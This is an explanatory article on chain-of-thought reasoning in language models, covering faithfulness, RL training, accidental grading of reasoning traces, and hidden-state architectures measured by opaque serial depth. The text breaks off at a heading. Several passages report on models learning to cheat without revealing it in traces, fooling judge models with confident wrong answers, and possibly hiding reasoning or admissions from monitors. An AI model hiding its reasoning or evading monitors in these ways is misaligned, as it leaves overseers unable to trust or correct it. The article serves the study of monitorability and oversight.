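# Reasoning in language models and the reliability of its logical steps

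## What a reasoning step is and the properties it can have

Large language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer a question. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. People read it to find where an answer went wrong, or to decide whether to trust an answer that they cannot check. How much they can learn from it depends on several properties that are easy to confuse: whether each step follows from what comes before it, whether the answer depends on the steps or the model reached it some other way, and whether the text accurately describes the computation inside the model or is only convincing.

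### How a model produces text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words so far by giving each candidate a probability. In the textbook's illustration, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "so long and thanks for". Strictly, a language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, while the German word *Energieinhalt* ("energy content") is split into three tokens.

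To compute those numbers, the program replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers long, and sends the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the output of the layer below, using parameters fixed during training. The intermediate lists are the model's hidden states, which are not text and which users never see. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass, and it ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary.

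A separate rule then picks one token. Raschka explains in *autoregressive text generation* that the rule may take the most probable token or draw one at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different traces on different runs. The program adds the chosen token to the input and starts the next pass on the longer text. If "Every effort moves you" yields a comma, the next pass starts with the phrase and its comma. The loop runs until the model produces an end token or the text reaches a length limit.

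The model writes both its trace and its answer through this one loop, with no other component logging its work, and every token of the trace becomes input to later passes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare the written tokens to working memory. The comparison is based on the transformer, the layered design that nearly all leading models share. Inside a transformer, information moves up through the layers and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never down, so a high layer's results can reach the low layers only as a written token, at the start of a later pass. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, also describe this limit, noting that a single pass has a fixed depth and so cannot keep searching until it meets a stopping condition, whereas written steps can continue for as long as the problem requires.

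Besides the text, later passes also use hidden states, the numbers computed for earlier tokens, which the program usually stores to avoid recomputing them. A long chain of dependent calculations has to go through the text at some point, but a short one can happen entirely in the hidden states, whatever the text is about.

### Premises, conclusions and a question about a permit

Whether a step follows is a matter of logic. A premise is a statement that an argument takes as given, and the conclusion is the statement that the premises should support. Take three premises about a permit office:

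- Every permit holder paid the fee.
- Everyone who paid the fee has a receipt.
- Ana holds a permit.

We can infer in two steps that Ana has a receipt. She holds a permit, so she paid, and because she paid, she has a receipt.

The argument about Ana is valid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The premises themselves need not be true. One of the encyclopedia's examples starts from the premises that all toasters are made of gold and that everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and it validly concludes that all toasters are time-travel devices. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. If the permit office had waived the fee for one holder, the argument about Ana would still be valid but no longer sound.

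Premises are consistent when they can all be true together. The toaster premises are false but consistent, because we can imagine a world in which both are true.

According to a logic text from the CAUL OER Collective, an argument with true premises and a false conclusion must be invalid. Any other combination of true and false statements leaves open whether the argument is valid. The encyclopedia gives an example in which all popes reside at the Vatican, John Paul II resides at the Vatican, and therefore John Paul II is a pope. All three statements were true while he was pope, but the argument is invalid because someone who isn't a pope, such as a gardener, could also live at the Vatican.

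### Four traces that end in the same answer

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, divide a model's work on a problem into the query, the trace and the answer. A step is one sentence or line of the trace that states an intermediate conclusion or action. The boundaries between steps are partly a convention, because a researcher can split the same text at each sentence or at each blank line and get a different number of steps. A step is valid if it must be true whenever the premises and earlier steps it uses are true.

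Here is a trace for the permit question in which nothing is wrong:

> Ana holds a permit, so she paid the fee. She paid the fee, so she has a receipt. The answer is yes.

Both inferences are valid. Suppose the model also uses them, so that if someone changes the first sentence to "so she did not pay the fee" and lets the model continue from there, the answer is no longer yes. Causal dependence is the degree to which changing the written steps changes the answer. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, says such an edit is possible because a researcher can restart a model from an altered trace, and the model cannot distinguish the altered words from its own. Dependence can also vary within a trace, since the answer may depend on one sentence but not on the next. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) therefore separates whether the trace as a whole affects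 the answer from how the steps depend on one another.

A right answer can sit on top of a bad step:

> Every permit holder paid the fee, so everyone who paid the fee holds a permit. Ana holds a permit, so she paid the fee. Everyone who paid has a receipt, so the answer is yes.

The first inference is invalid because the premises allow for someone who paid and was then refused a permit. The answer is still correct because the later sentences can follow from the original rule without the reversed one. But if the next question is whether Ben, who paid, holds a permit, the reversed rule gives a "yes" that the premises do not support. Nwadike and colleagues worry about such errors when people use traces for debugging or teaching, or when a model goes on to operate other software, since one wrong step can cause harm later even if the current answer is correct.

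A leap, which omits an intermediate step, is different from an error. "Ana holds a permit, so she has a receipt" leaves out the fee. Lee and Hockenmaier would count that step as valid, because a reader can still deduce it from the premises, and would record the gap as a lack of coherence. A stricter checker that considered only what the sentence itself cites would reject it. Two researchers can therefore agree on the logic but disagree about how many steps of a trace are valid.

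Now add a line to the prompt: "A colleague thinks the answer is yes." Without that line, let us say, the model would have answered no. With it, the model answers yes whatever steps come in between. It writes:

> Ana holds a permit, so she paid the fee. She paid the fee, so she has a receipt. The answer is yes.

This trace has the same words as the faultless one, and every step is still valid. But the answer does not depend on the steps, because the hint had fixed it before the first step was written. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents such a case as a direct path from prompt to answer that bypasses the trace. The trace also lacks disclosure, which requires the text to name a factor that changed the answer. Adding the sentence "my colleague suggested yes and I am going along with it" would provide disclosure, but the answer still would not depend on the steps.

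A model's failure to disclose a hint does not prove that its reasoning steps had no effect on the answer, either. The hint can influence which steps the model writes, and those steps can then determine the answer without mentioning the hint. Nwadike and colleagues relay this objection from Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that many tests don't distinguish having a causal role from being mentioned. The objection seems right and is a good reason to measure the two properties separately.

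The last trace has no hint behind it:

> I applied the rule about permits, then the rule about fees, and found that Ana has a receipt. The answer is yes.

Suppose the hidden states matched the question to a familiar kind of puzzle, with two general rules and a named person, where the answer is nearly always yes, instead of working through the steps in the trace. The model would then still answer yes if "everyone who paid" were changed to "hardly anyone who paid". The trace reads well and its logic is good, but it lacks faithfulness, which is a match between the trace and the computation that produced the answer.

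Careful reading will not reveal whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this match faithfulness. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and argue that human judges can rate only plausibility. Anyone who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An editing test can also miss a mismatch, because a model may rely on the written line "Ana paid the fee" to reach its answer even if it produced that line by matching patterns.

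### What researchers mean by faithfulness

"Faithfulness" is the most confusing of these terms because it has two meanings. Lee and Hockenmaier found that the literature uses it for both: agreement between a step and the query or earlier steps, which is close to validity, and agreement between the trace and the model's internal process. Only the second meaning concerns the hidden states. A trace can be faithful in that second sense and still be wrong, for example when a model reverses the rule about permit holders and the trace accurately reports the reversal. For this reason, *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) warns its evaluators not to confuse faithfulness with the correctness of the steps.

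Definitions differ even within the internal sense. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between two processes, the spread of information through the hidden states and its gradual appearance in the text. Nwadike and colleagues ask whether the trace reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on, and propose testing this by changing a step that ought to matter. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions. The individual steps must matter to the answer, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning should be "sound". By sound they mean that it meets the standards of good reasoning in its field, not that it is a valid argument from true premises, as a logician would mean. They say that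 soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, but they also call all four conditions jointly necessary.

Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible under any of these definitions, because a few sentences cannot contain everything that the model's layers compute. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness measured by degree, and Barez and colleagues accept that a trace may leave out causally unimportant details. Because there are so many definitions, a claim that a model's traces are "unfaithful" means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

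Some uses of a trace don't require it to be fully faithful. Monitorability is how well a human or automated reader can predict or detect a model's behavior from its trace. Korbak and colleagues argue that an incomplete trace can still be worth monitoring. Conversely, a trace can seem faithful but be hard to monitor if it omits a key factor, a distinction that *Lie to Me* (2026) adopts from earlier work.

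A correct answer establishes none of these properties. All four traces above end in the correct "yes", which a random guess would produce half the time. Nwadike and colleagues list other ways to reach a right answer, such as recalling the question from training data or following a strong association between words. A wrong answer is a little more informative, because if the premises are true and the answer is false, some of the reasoning between them is invalid. The trace may still be a faithful record of the mistake.

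### When the premises conflict

If the permit question had a fourth premise, "Ana did not pay the fee," the premises would conflict, but the conflict would appear only after one inference. Ana holds a permit and every permit holder paid, so Ana paid, which contradicts the new premise. A program that compared the premises two at a time would miss this, because any two of the four could be true together.

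The conflict doesn't involve the rule about receipts. Dropping any one of the other three premises makes the rest consistent. Ana may have no permit, the office may have excused her from the fee, or she may have paid, and nothing in the problem determines which. In classical logic, inconsistent premises entail every statement, so "yes" and "no" both follow validly, and no argument that uses all four premises can be sound. But each step of the earlier two-step trace is still valid, and a model could repeat that trace word for word and answer "yes" without using the premise that Ana did not pay.

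## How prompting and training produce written steps

Any language model could have produced the permit traces if something made it write steps before its answer. In 2022 this was usually the prompt. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked examples in front of each question. Each example had a few sentences of reasoning between the problem and its answer, which ordinary examples leave out. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reprints one in which Roger has five tennis balls and buys two more cans, and the solution begins with how many he had at the start. With those eight examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, set a record on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems, without any change to its parameters. It beat a version of GPT-3 that had extra training and a second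 model to check its solutions.

Nye and colleagues had already used written intermediate results, which they called scratchpads, mainly to help models work through computer programs. Later in 2022, Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with the instruction "Let's think step by step". As *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes, this made the technique easy to use.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point to two findings against the idea that worked examples help by teaching the model a method. Kojima's instruction contains no method, and other researchers found that examples with incorrect steps also helped. Writing out the steps therefore seems to account for some of the improvement. But extra length alone is not enough. When Wei and colleagues had a model write a row of dots as long as the solution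 would have been, it did no better than when it answered at once.

### Why writing extends what a model can compute

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and someone reads out a thousand shuffles and asks where each cup ends up. A person would write down the arrangement after every shuffle. A model that answers immediately has to combine all the shuffles within its layers. It could use fewer layers by combining the shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, which would take about ten rounds. But a longer list needs more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed.

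A model that writes the arrangement after each shuffle only has to apply one shuffle at a time. The written arrangement enters the next forward pass at the bottom layer, so every layer can process it. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. A row of dots can't do this because dots don't record the arrangement.

Two sets of theorems make the idea exact by classifying problems according to the circuits that can solve them. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. The class AC⁰ contains problems that can be solved with AND, OR and NOT gates by circuits whose depth is constant and whose size grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n. TC⁰ also allows gates that output the majority of their inputs. Both classes describe work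 that can be done almost entirely in parallel.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) study transformers whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text length. Li and colleagues' main results instead assume fixed precision, with rounding after every operation, which is closer to real hardware.

| Steps written before the answer | Merrill and Sabharwal | Li and colleagues |
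|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ (from earlier work) | At most AC⁰ |
| About log n | At most L, the problems solvable with memory of order log n | Still at most AC⁰ |
| About n | All regular languages, and nothing beyond context-sensitive languages | All regular languages |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P | Exactly P/poly |

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize in one pass. The cup problem is regular because there are only 120 arrangements to track. Context-sensitive languages are those a machine can recognize with memory proportional to the input's length. P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and P/poly is similar but allows a different circuit, and here a different transformer, for each input length.

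Merrill and Sabharwal show that, for any number of steps t(n), a transformer that writes t(n) steps can do whatever a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do in time t(n), because each written step can simulate one step of the machine. They also show that a Turing machine can simulate the transformer with memory of order t(n) + log n, or in time of about t(n)² + n². The first result requires some idealized features, including attention that spreads evenly over the tokens it selects and a slightly generalized form of normalization. The second result holds with or without those features.

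Li and colleagues prove their version by building a transformer that simulates a circuit gate by gate. The position embeddings, which are the numbers that mark each token's position in the text, encode the circuit. At each step the model looks up the values of two earlier gates, computes the next gate and writes down its value, so T steps are enough for a circuit of size T. They also show that very short traces add little because a trace of log n binary tokens has only about n possible contents, so a shallow circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise could not name a concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

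Some of these problems are close to the permit question. If every rule has a single condition, such as "everyone who paid has a receipt", then one fact leads to another exactly when a path connects them in a network of arrows. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a number of steps proportional to n² is enough to check this, while a model that answers at once cannot do so for networks of every size. Their construction needs polynomially many steps for rules with several conditions, such as "if A and B, then C". The negative results here depend on unproven but widely held conjectures, for instance that TC⁰ does not contain all of P. However, it is proven without any conjecture that no AC⁰ circuit can tell whether a long string has an odd number of ones, so Li and colleagues' fixed-precision transformer can't either, unless it writes a running tally.

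Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on four problems, including a five-item version of the cup problem. Without a trace, accuracy on the cup problem was mostly about 20%, the rate of random guessing among five options, but with a trace the models solved it. Training on traces also gives a model more information about the solution, so they added a control in which the model was trained to predict the same intermediate results but never wrote them into its own input. The control did worse than the trace condition on all three tasks thought to require serial work. To save computation, they scored the trace condition by whether the model could predict each token of a correct trace, so it never had to recover from its own mistakes.

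The theorems concern what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters. They don't show that training will find that setting, or that a model will use its trace this way when it has a shortcut. The trace in Li and colleagues' proof is also a list of zeros and ones, not an explanation. The computation may depend on every digit, but the list wouldn't help a reader who lacked the circuit diagram.

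Filler such as dots may help newer models slightly. Anthropic wrote in an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview that recent Claude models gain a little from filler such as "1 2 3" in place of a trace. The extra tokens give the model more passes for parallel work, but they don't carry results from one step to the next. Anthropic judged this kind of reasoning much weaker than ordinary written reasoning.

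### Training on worked solutions

A prompt can get a model to write steps that it is already able to write. To make the model write steps routinely, developers use supervised fine-tuning. They train the model on questions with written solutions, adjusting its parameters so that each next token of the solution becomes more probable. The next-token objective is the same as in earlier training, but developers choose the examples.

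A model trained on human-written solutions learns to produce similar text, with the same omissions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper describing the Chinese company DeepSeek's first widely known reasoning model, argues that human solutions often omit reflection and checking. People tend to write up the approach that worked, so a model trained only on their solutions has few examples to learn from in which someone notices a mistake and goes back to fix it.

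Solutions can also come from another model. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on traces from its large model, which made the smaller models much better at reasoning. But a small model trained this way is copying text produced by a different model's computation. It may learn to carry out the steps, or it may learn to write them while reaching the answer in its own way. The training objective is the same in both cases.

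### Rewarding right answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning steps, so training needs no pre-written solutions. A program checks the final answers, and training makes outputs with correct answers more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this method in more detail than most developers publish, though the paper is old for this field.

DeepSeek first trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning. It instructed the model only to write its reasoning and then an answer, each inside its own markers. The reward had two equally weighted parts. One checked the answer, by comparing a number with the known result or running code against tests, and the other checked that the markers were in place. Nothing scored the reasoning itself, so apart from the format check, this was an outcome reward.

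For each question the model wrote 16 outputs, and the algorithm compared them with one another. The comparison produces a number called the advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward of one output, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. For example, a smaller group of eight might have two right answers, which earn 1, and six wrong ones, which earn 0. If all eight follow the format, the format reward is the same for each and cancels out. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right output gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58.

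A correct output gets a larger advantage when fewer of the eight are correct. If only one were right, its advantage would be about +2.65, whereas if seven were right, each would get about +0.38. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, no output differs from the mean, so the model learns nothing from the answers. Training therefore needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

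Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. It also caps how much any one output can contribute to an update and penalizes drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

The advantage applies to the whole output, so every token in it gets the same credit. Suppose the two outputs with the right answer are the faultless permit trace and the one that reverses the rule about permit holders. Every token in both gets +1.73, including those in the invalid sentence. If a wrong output contains four valid steps and one slip, all five steps get −0.58.

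Training on many questions corrects some of these errors. The reversed rule would give a wrong answer about whether Ben holds a permit, and the penalty for that answer would discourage the model from using the rule. An invalid step that never changes an answer isn't corrected this way. Mathematics problems with numerical answers help because a model is unlikely to guess the right number, while a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

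An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, can assign different credit to different tokens. It trains a second model to estimate, at each point in the text, how much reward is still to come. DeepSeek dropped the second model because it is usually about as large as the model being trained, and because predicting the final result from a half-finished trace is hard.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. The traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, even though training did not reward length. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent, often before a second attempt at a calculation. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment". A safer inference is that traces with such passages ended in right answers more often, since the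 reward measured little else.

DeepSeek describes this reasoning as emerging from the reinforcement learning. According to its appendix, however, the underlying model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and on some web pages that contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek explains that this exposure let the model generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. On this account, the process seems more like selection than invention, though selection repeated over 10,400 training steps can change a model greatly.

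R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, as one would expect from a reward that ignores readability. To make the released model, DeepSeek-R1, more readable, the company started with supervised training on thousands of examples in a conversational style. It then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for the proportion of words in the target language. This reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks. The company finished with another round of supervised training, on about 800,000 samples according to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), and another round of reinforcement learning.

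The last round also used learned models to score responses. DeepSeek applied the helpfulness model only to the final summary, so as to interfere less with the reasoning, but applied the safety model to the whole response, including the trace. So two of R1's rewards, the ones for language and safety, depended on the words of the trace and not just on the answer.

### Scoring the steps themselves

An obvious remedy for giving every token equal credit is a process reward, which scores each step separately. In the best-known early work, from 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark each step of model-written maths solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, then trained a reward model to predict the marks. That model was better at picking correct solutions out of a large pool than one trained only on final answers. They used it to choose among finished solutions, which is easier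 than using it as a reward in training, because the model that wrote the solutions was not being trained to raise its scores.

Paying people to mark steps is expensive, so later researchers generated the marks automatically. A program restarts the model many times from a given step and labels the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. These labels are useful, but they measure whether a step is promising rather than whether it is valid. The reversed permit rule would score well because most continuations from it would still end in "yes", while a valid step that leads into a difficult calculation could score badly. Catching the reversed rule requires labels from a person or program that checks the inference itself.

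Using step scores as a reward is also difficult because a learned judge makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning tends to reinforce them, since text that wrongly earns a high score is rewarded as much as text that deserves one. DeepSeek used no learned judge on reasoning tasks, for either answers or steps, for this reason, and added that retraining the judges would have taken considerable resources. Anthropic's April report describes a trick that exploits this weakness, in which a model states a wrong answer so confidently that a judging model accepts it. Anthropic included it among the known tricks it used to test its training monitors, which did not detect it reliably.

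A judge can also score what a trace reveals about the model's intentions. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers rewarded models for traces in which a monitor found no sign of cheating. A little of this training made the models more capable and better behaved, but after too much, they still cheated at a significant rate without showing it in the trace. The researchers concluded that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on traces, and accept some loss of performance, to keep the traces useful for monitoring.

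### Rewards that scored traces by accident

Keeping traces out of the reward has proved difficult. Anthropic disclosed in its April 2026 report that a technical error had let reward code read the traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview. The error affected only three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases this code included preference models, which judge how good a response is. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

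Anthropic does not know whether this changed how the final model reasons, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. The report also mentions a deliberate exception to Anthropic's rule against training on traces. Filters with access to traces had screened some of the supervised training data, which came from transcripts of earlier models.

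Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also describes two earlier lapses. One, according to Redwood, an AI safety research organization, was a separate error in the training of Opus 4.6, which affected far fewer episodes, most of them near the end of training. The other involved Opus 4. The problem continued in later models. Webull, a brokerage that carries financial news, reports that Anthropic has since estimated that reasoning traces leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and aims to bring this below 0.1%.

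OpenAI found a similar fault after building a system to scan its past training runs. Language models that graded outputs during reinforcement learning had been able to read the traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the outputs. It isn't clear whether that figure covers all of the model's reinforcement learning or only part of it, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 8%.

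OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably slight because access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed roughly constant through the affected training. It also repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no change in that measure.

OpenAI showed its analysis to outsiders before publishing it. Redwood Research mostly agreed with it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare events. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader marked down only those, the model could learn to stop mentioning it. The average score would change too little to notice, and the monitorability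 measure might not change at all. On these numbers, the grader would mark down about 15 outputs in a million for this reason (the review gives a figure ten times higher, which looks like an arithmetic slip). Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%.

That small share of training could still matter because the full run is enormous. OpenAI had tested various amounts of deliberate pressure on traces, and all but one of those tests affected more samples than were affected in training any of the released models. Redwood found this convincing for the properties OpenAI had tested, such as how confident a trace sounds, but doubted that the result carries over to rare admissions, which may respond to training at a different rate.

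### Whether outcome rewards favor faithful traces

Even if a developer makes no such mistakes and rewards only the answer, the traces may not match the computation behind them. Pavel Izmailov, a professor at New York University who also works with Anthropic's reasoning model team, doubts that the usual training gives models an incentive to make them match. "I would say the chances are not very high," he told the magazine *Quanta*, as NYU's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports.

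The case for more optimism is that the depth limit forces long sequential reasoning to pass through the text, where an outcome reward gives the model no reason to disguise it. Anthropic makes a cautious version of this argument for Mythos Preview. It has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning, but it claims that when the text leaves something out, the model probably isn't doing long sequential reasoning about it.

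Anthropic reports that replacing the model's trace with a paraphrase did not reduce the model's ability to finish mathematics problems. If the model had been storing results in a private code, for instance in its choice of synonyms, rewording should have destroyed them. This is a good test for hidden codes in mathematics, but it can't detect omissions, because if a trace leaves out a hint, its paraphrase will too.

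An outcome reward can also affect the trace, because the same parameters produce the trace and the answer. Redwood notes this spillover from training on outputs. A model that learns to sound agreeable in its answers may come to sound agreeable in its reasoning too. Redwood thinks it very plausible that this, or supervised training on the outputs of earlier models, affects monitorability more than the accidental scoring did. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI paper behind the measure used in that investigation, identifies length penalties as another pressure, since they encourage a model to compress what it writes.

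Izmailov's doubt and Anthropic's claim are compatible, because an outcome reward favors text that is useful to later passes, whether or not it accurately describes how the model produced it. If two of the eight answers in a group are right, the line "Ana paid the fee" in one of those two gets +1.73 whether the model derived it or matched a pattern.

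## Reasoning carried out in hidden states

A transformer has to write out a long calculation because each forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers. Some newer designs loosen that limit by doing extra computation between tokens without writing it out as text. A model can run the same layers several times before it produces a token, or it can take one of its own hidden states as input in place of a word.

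### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends its hidden states through the same layers more than once. Raschka explains the idea with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model with 22 layers. It runs the hidden states through all 22, then runs the result through them again before picking a token. The model therefore performs 44 layer applications but stores parameters for only 22 layers. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for 192 layer applications.

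Looping saves parameters but not computation, since the second pass takes as much computation as the first. In a 2025 study that Raschka summarizes, repeating layers improved performance on multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much information the model memorized.

Geiping and colleagues (2025) tested how far looping can go, using a model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has only eight layers, and it repeats the middle four. For each new token, the model does the following:

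1. Two initial layers process the input.
2. Four shared layers take the output of the initial layers, combined with the hidden state left by the previous loop, and produce a new hidden state.
3. The program repeats the second step as often as required. The initial layers' output enters again each time, so the model never loses access to the input.
4. Two final layers turn the last hidden state into scores for the next token.

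With 32 loops, this comes to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer applications per token.

The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training so that the model would work with different amounts of computation. A user can then choose 8, 32 or 64 loops, or have the model stop once another loop barely changes the probabilities for the next token. Performance on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, leveled off after about eight loops. Performance on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, improved with more loops. This difference fits the idea that loops help most where one result depends on another. The model can still write a trace, and the loops add computation before each of its tokens.

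Since then, developers have mostly settled on a small number of loops. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought only small gains while making training slower and less stable. SMELT, a September 2026 study, compared looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token, total parameters and memory for earlier tokens. According to Raschka, the study estimates that looping cuts the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance by 6.8% to 18%. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, mentions unnamed studies with savings of 50% to 90%. SMELT's smaller figure is the better guide because the comparison held so much else constant.

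### Feeding back a thought instead of a word

A language model ordinarily feeds only the chosen token back into its first layer, not the rest of the information in its final hidden state. In 2024, Hao and colleagues at Meta published Coconut, a method that skips choosing a token during reasoning and feeds the final hidden state directly into the first layer as the next input. They call such a state a continuous thought. To train the model, they started with written solutions and replaced the steps with continuous thoughts a few at a time.

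Coconut, tested with the small model GPT-2, did better than written traces on a logic task that requires searching through many rules, but worse on GSM8K. So continuous thoughts can replace written steps on some problems, though results from so small a model are weak evidence about large ones.

Coconut also changes how training shapes the intermediate results. The calculation that adjusts a model's parameters cannot pass back through the all-or-nothing choice of a token, but it can pass back through a continuous thought, so training can nudge each thought toward whatever numbers help the next pass. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* argues that these nudges need not correspond to anything a person could put into words. Reinforcement learning on written traces, by contrast, mostly searches among texts that resemble what the model learned from people.

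Some designs fall between written and hidden reasoning. In some of these, the next input is an average of many token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. In another, called abstract chain of thought, the model writes individual tokens from a new vocabulary with no assigned meanings, so a reader could see every token without understanding the trace.

The full-bandwidth transformer, from August 2026, keeps the written token but mixes the previous pass's final hidden state into the next input. According to Raschka, a billion-parameter model of this kind wrote shorter traces on a set of mathematics problems without losing accuracy. The traces were no longer shorter after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. The researchers didn't check whether a larger ordinary model would have written equally short traces, so it is unclear how much reasoning had moved from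 the text into the hidden states.

### Small models that revise a puzzle

Recursive puzzle solvers write no reasoning trace. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the start-up Sapient Intelligence released in 2025, has about 27 million parameters and solves Sudoku, mazes and the grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. It consists of two small networks that exchange hidden states. One updates its state several times, then the other updates once and gives the first a new starting point. After several rounds, the model produces a complete grid, and an outer loop repeats the process from the final hidden states.

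The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the benchmark, tested the model by changing one part at a time. An ordinary transformer of the same size performed nearly as well as the hierarchy of a fast and a slow network that gives the model its name. The outer loop and training on altered copies of the puzzles mattered much more. The loop helped most when the model had also trained with it.

The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published later that year, provides similar evidence. It has one two-layer network of about 7 million parameters instead of two, yet it scored higher on ARC-AGI. The model keeps a draft answer and a separate working state. It updates the working state several times, uses it to revise the draft, and repeats the cycle. Both are specialized models trained on puzzles, so their success doesn't show that a general language model could reason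 without writing text.

### Counting the hidden steps

The amount of reasoning that a design could hide depends on its opaque serial depth, a measure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2026. It is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that doesn't pass through something readable. Redwood Research treats written tokens as readable if the model first learned them from human text, and gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

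depth = layers × (4⌈log₂ h⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

Here h is how many numbers a hidden state contains, n is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms arise because a circuit can add numbers in pairs, so adding 4,096 numbers takes 12 rounds.

If h = 4,096 and n = 131,072, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 operations. A model that runs 40 layers once has a depth of 3,280. A looped model that runs 10 layers eight times stores a quarter as many layers but has twice the depth, 6,560.

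| Design | Layers stored | Layer runs without readable text | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 layers, run once | 40 | 40 | 3,280 |
| 10 layers, looped eight times | 10 | 80 | 6,560 |
| 40 layers, 1,000 written trace tokens | 40 | 40 | 3,280 |
| 40 layers, 1,000 continuous thoughts | 40 | 40,000 | 3,280,000 |

A written trace doesn't add to the depth because every token interrupts the hidden chain. Continuous thoughts don't interrupt it, so a thousand of them multiply the depth by a thousand. For comparison, Redwood Research puts the depth of every open-source model that reasons in ordinary text at 17,000 or less. Modest looping is therefore similar to adding layers, which developers already do, but long chains of continuous thoughts reach depths far outside that range.

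The count is an upper limit on how much reasoning a model could do unseen, and a model may do much less. Redwood Research deliberately counts a trace as readable even if training has made it garbled, so that a developer can calculate the depth before training begins.

Different authors' counts of serial operations may not be comparable. The 2026 essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate of about 400 serial operations for one pass of GPT-3. Redwood's formula gives roughly 8,000 for the same model because it breaks each layer into much smaller operations.

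### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

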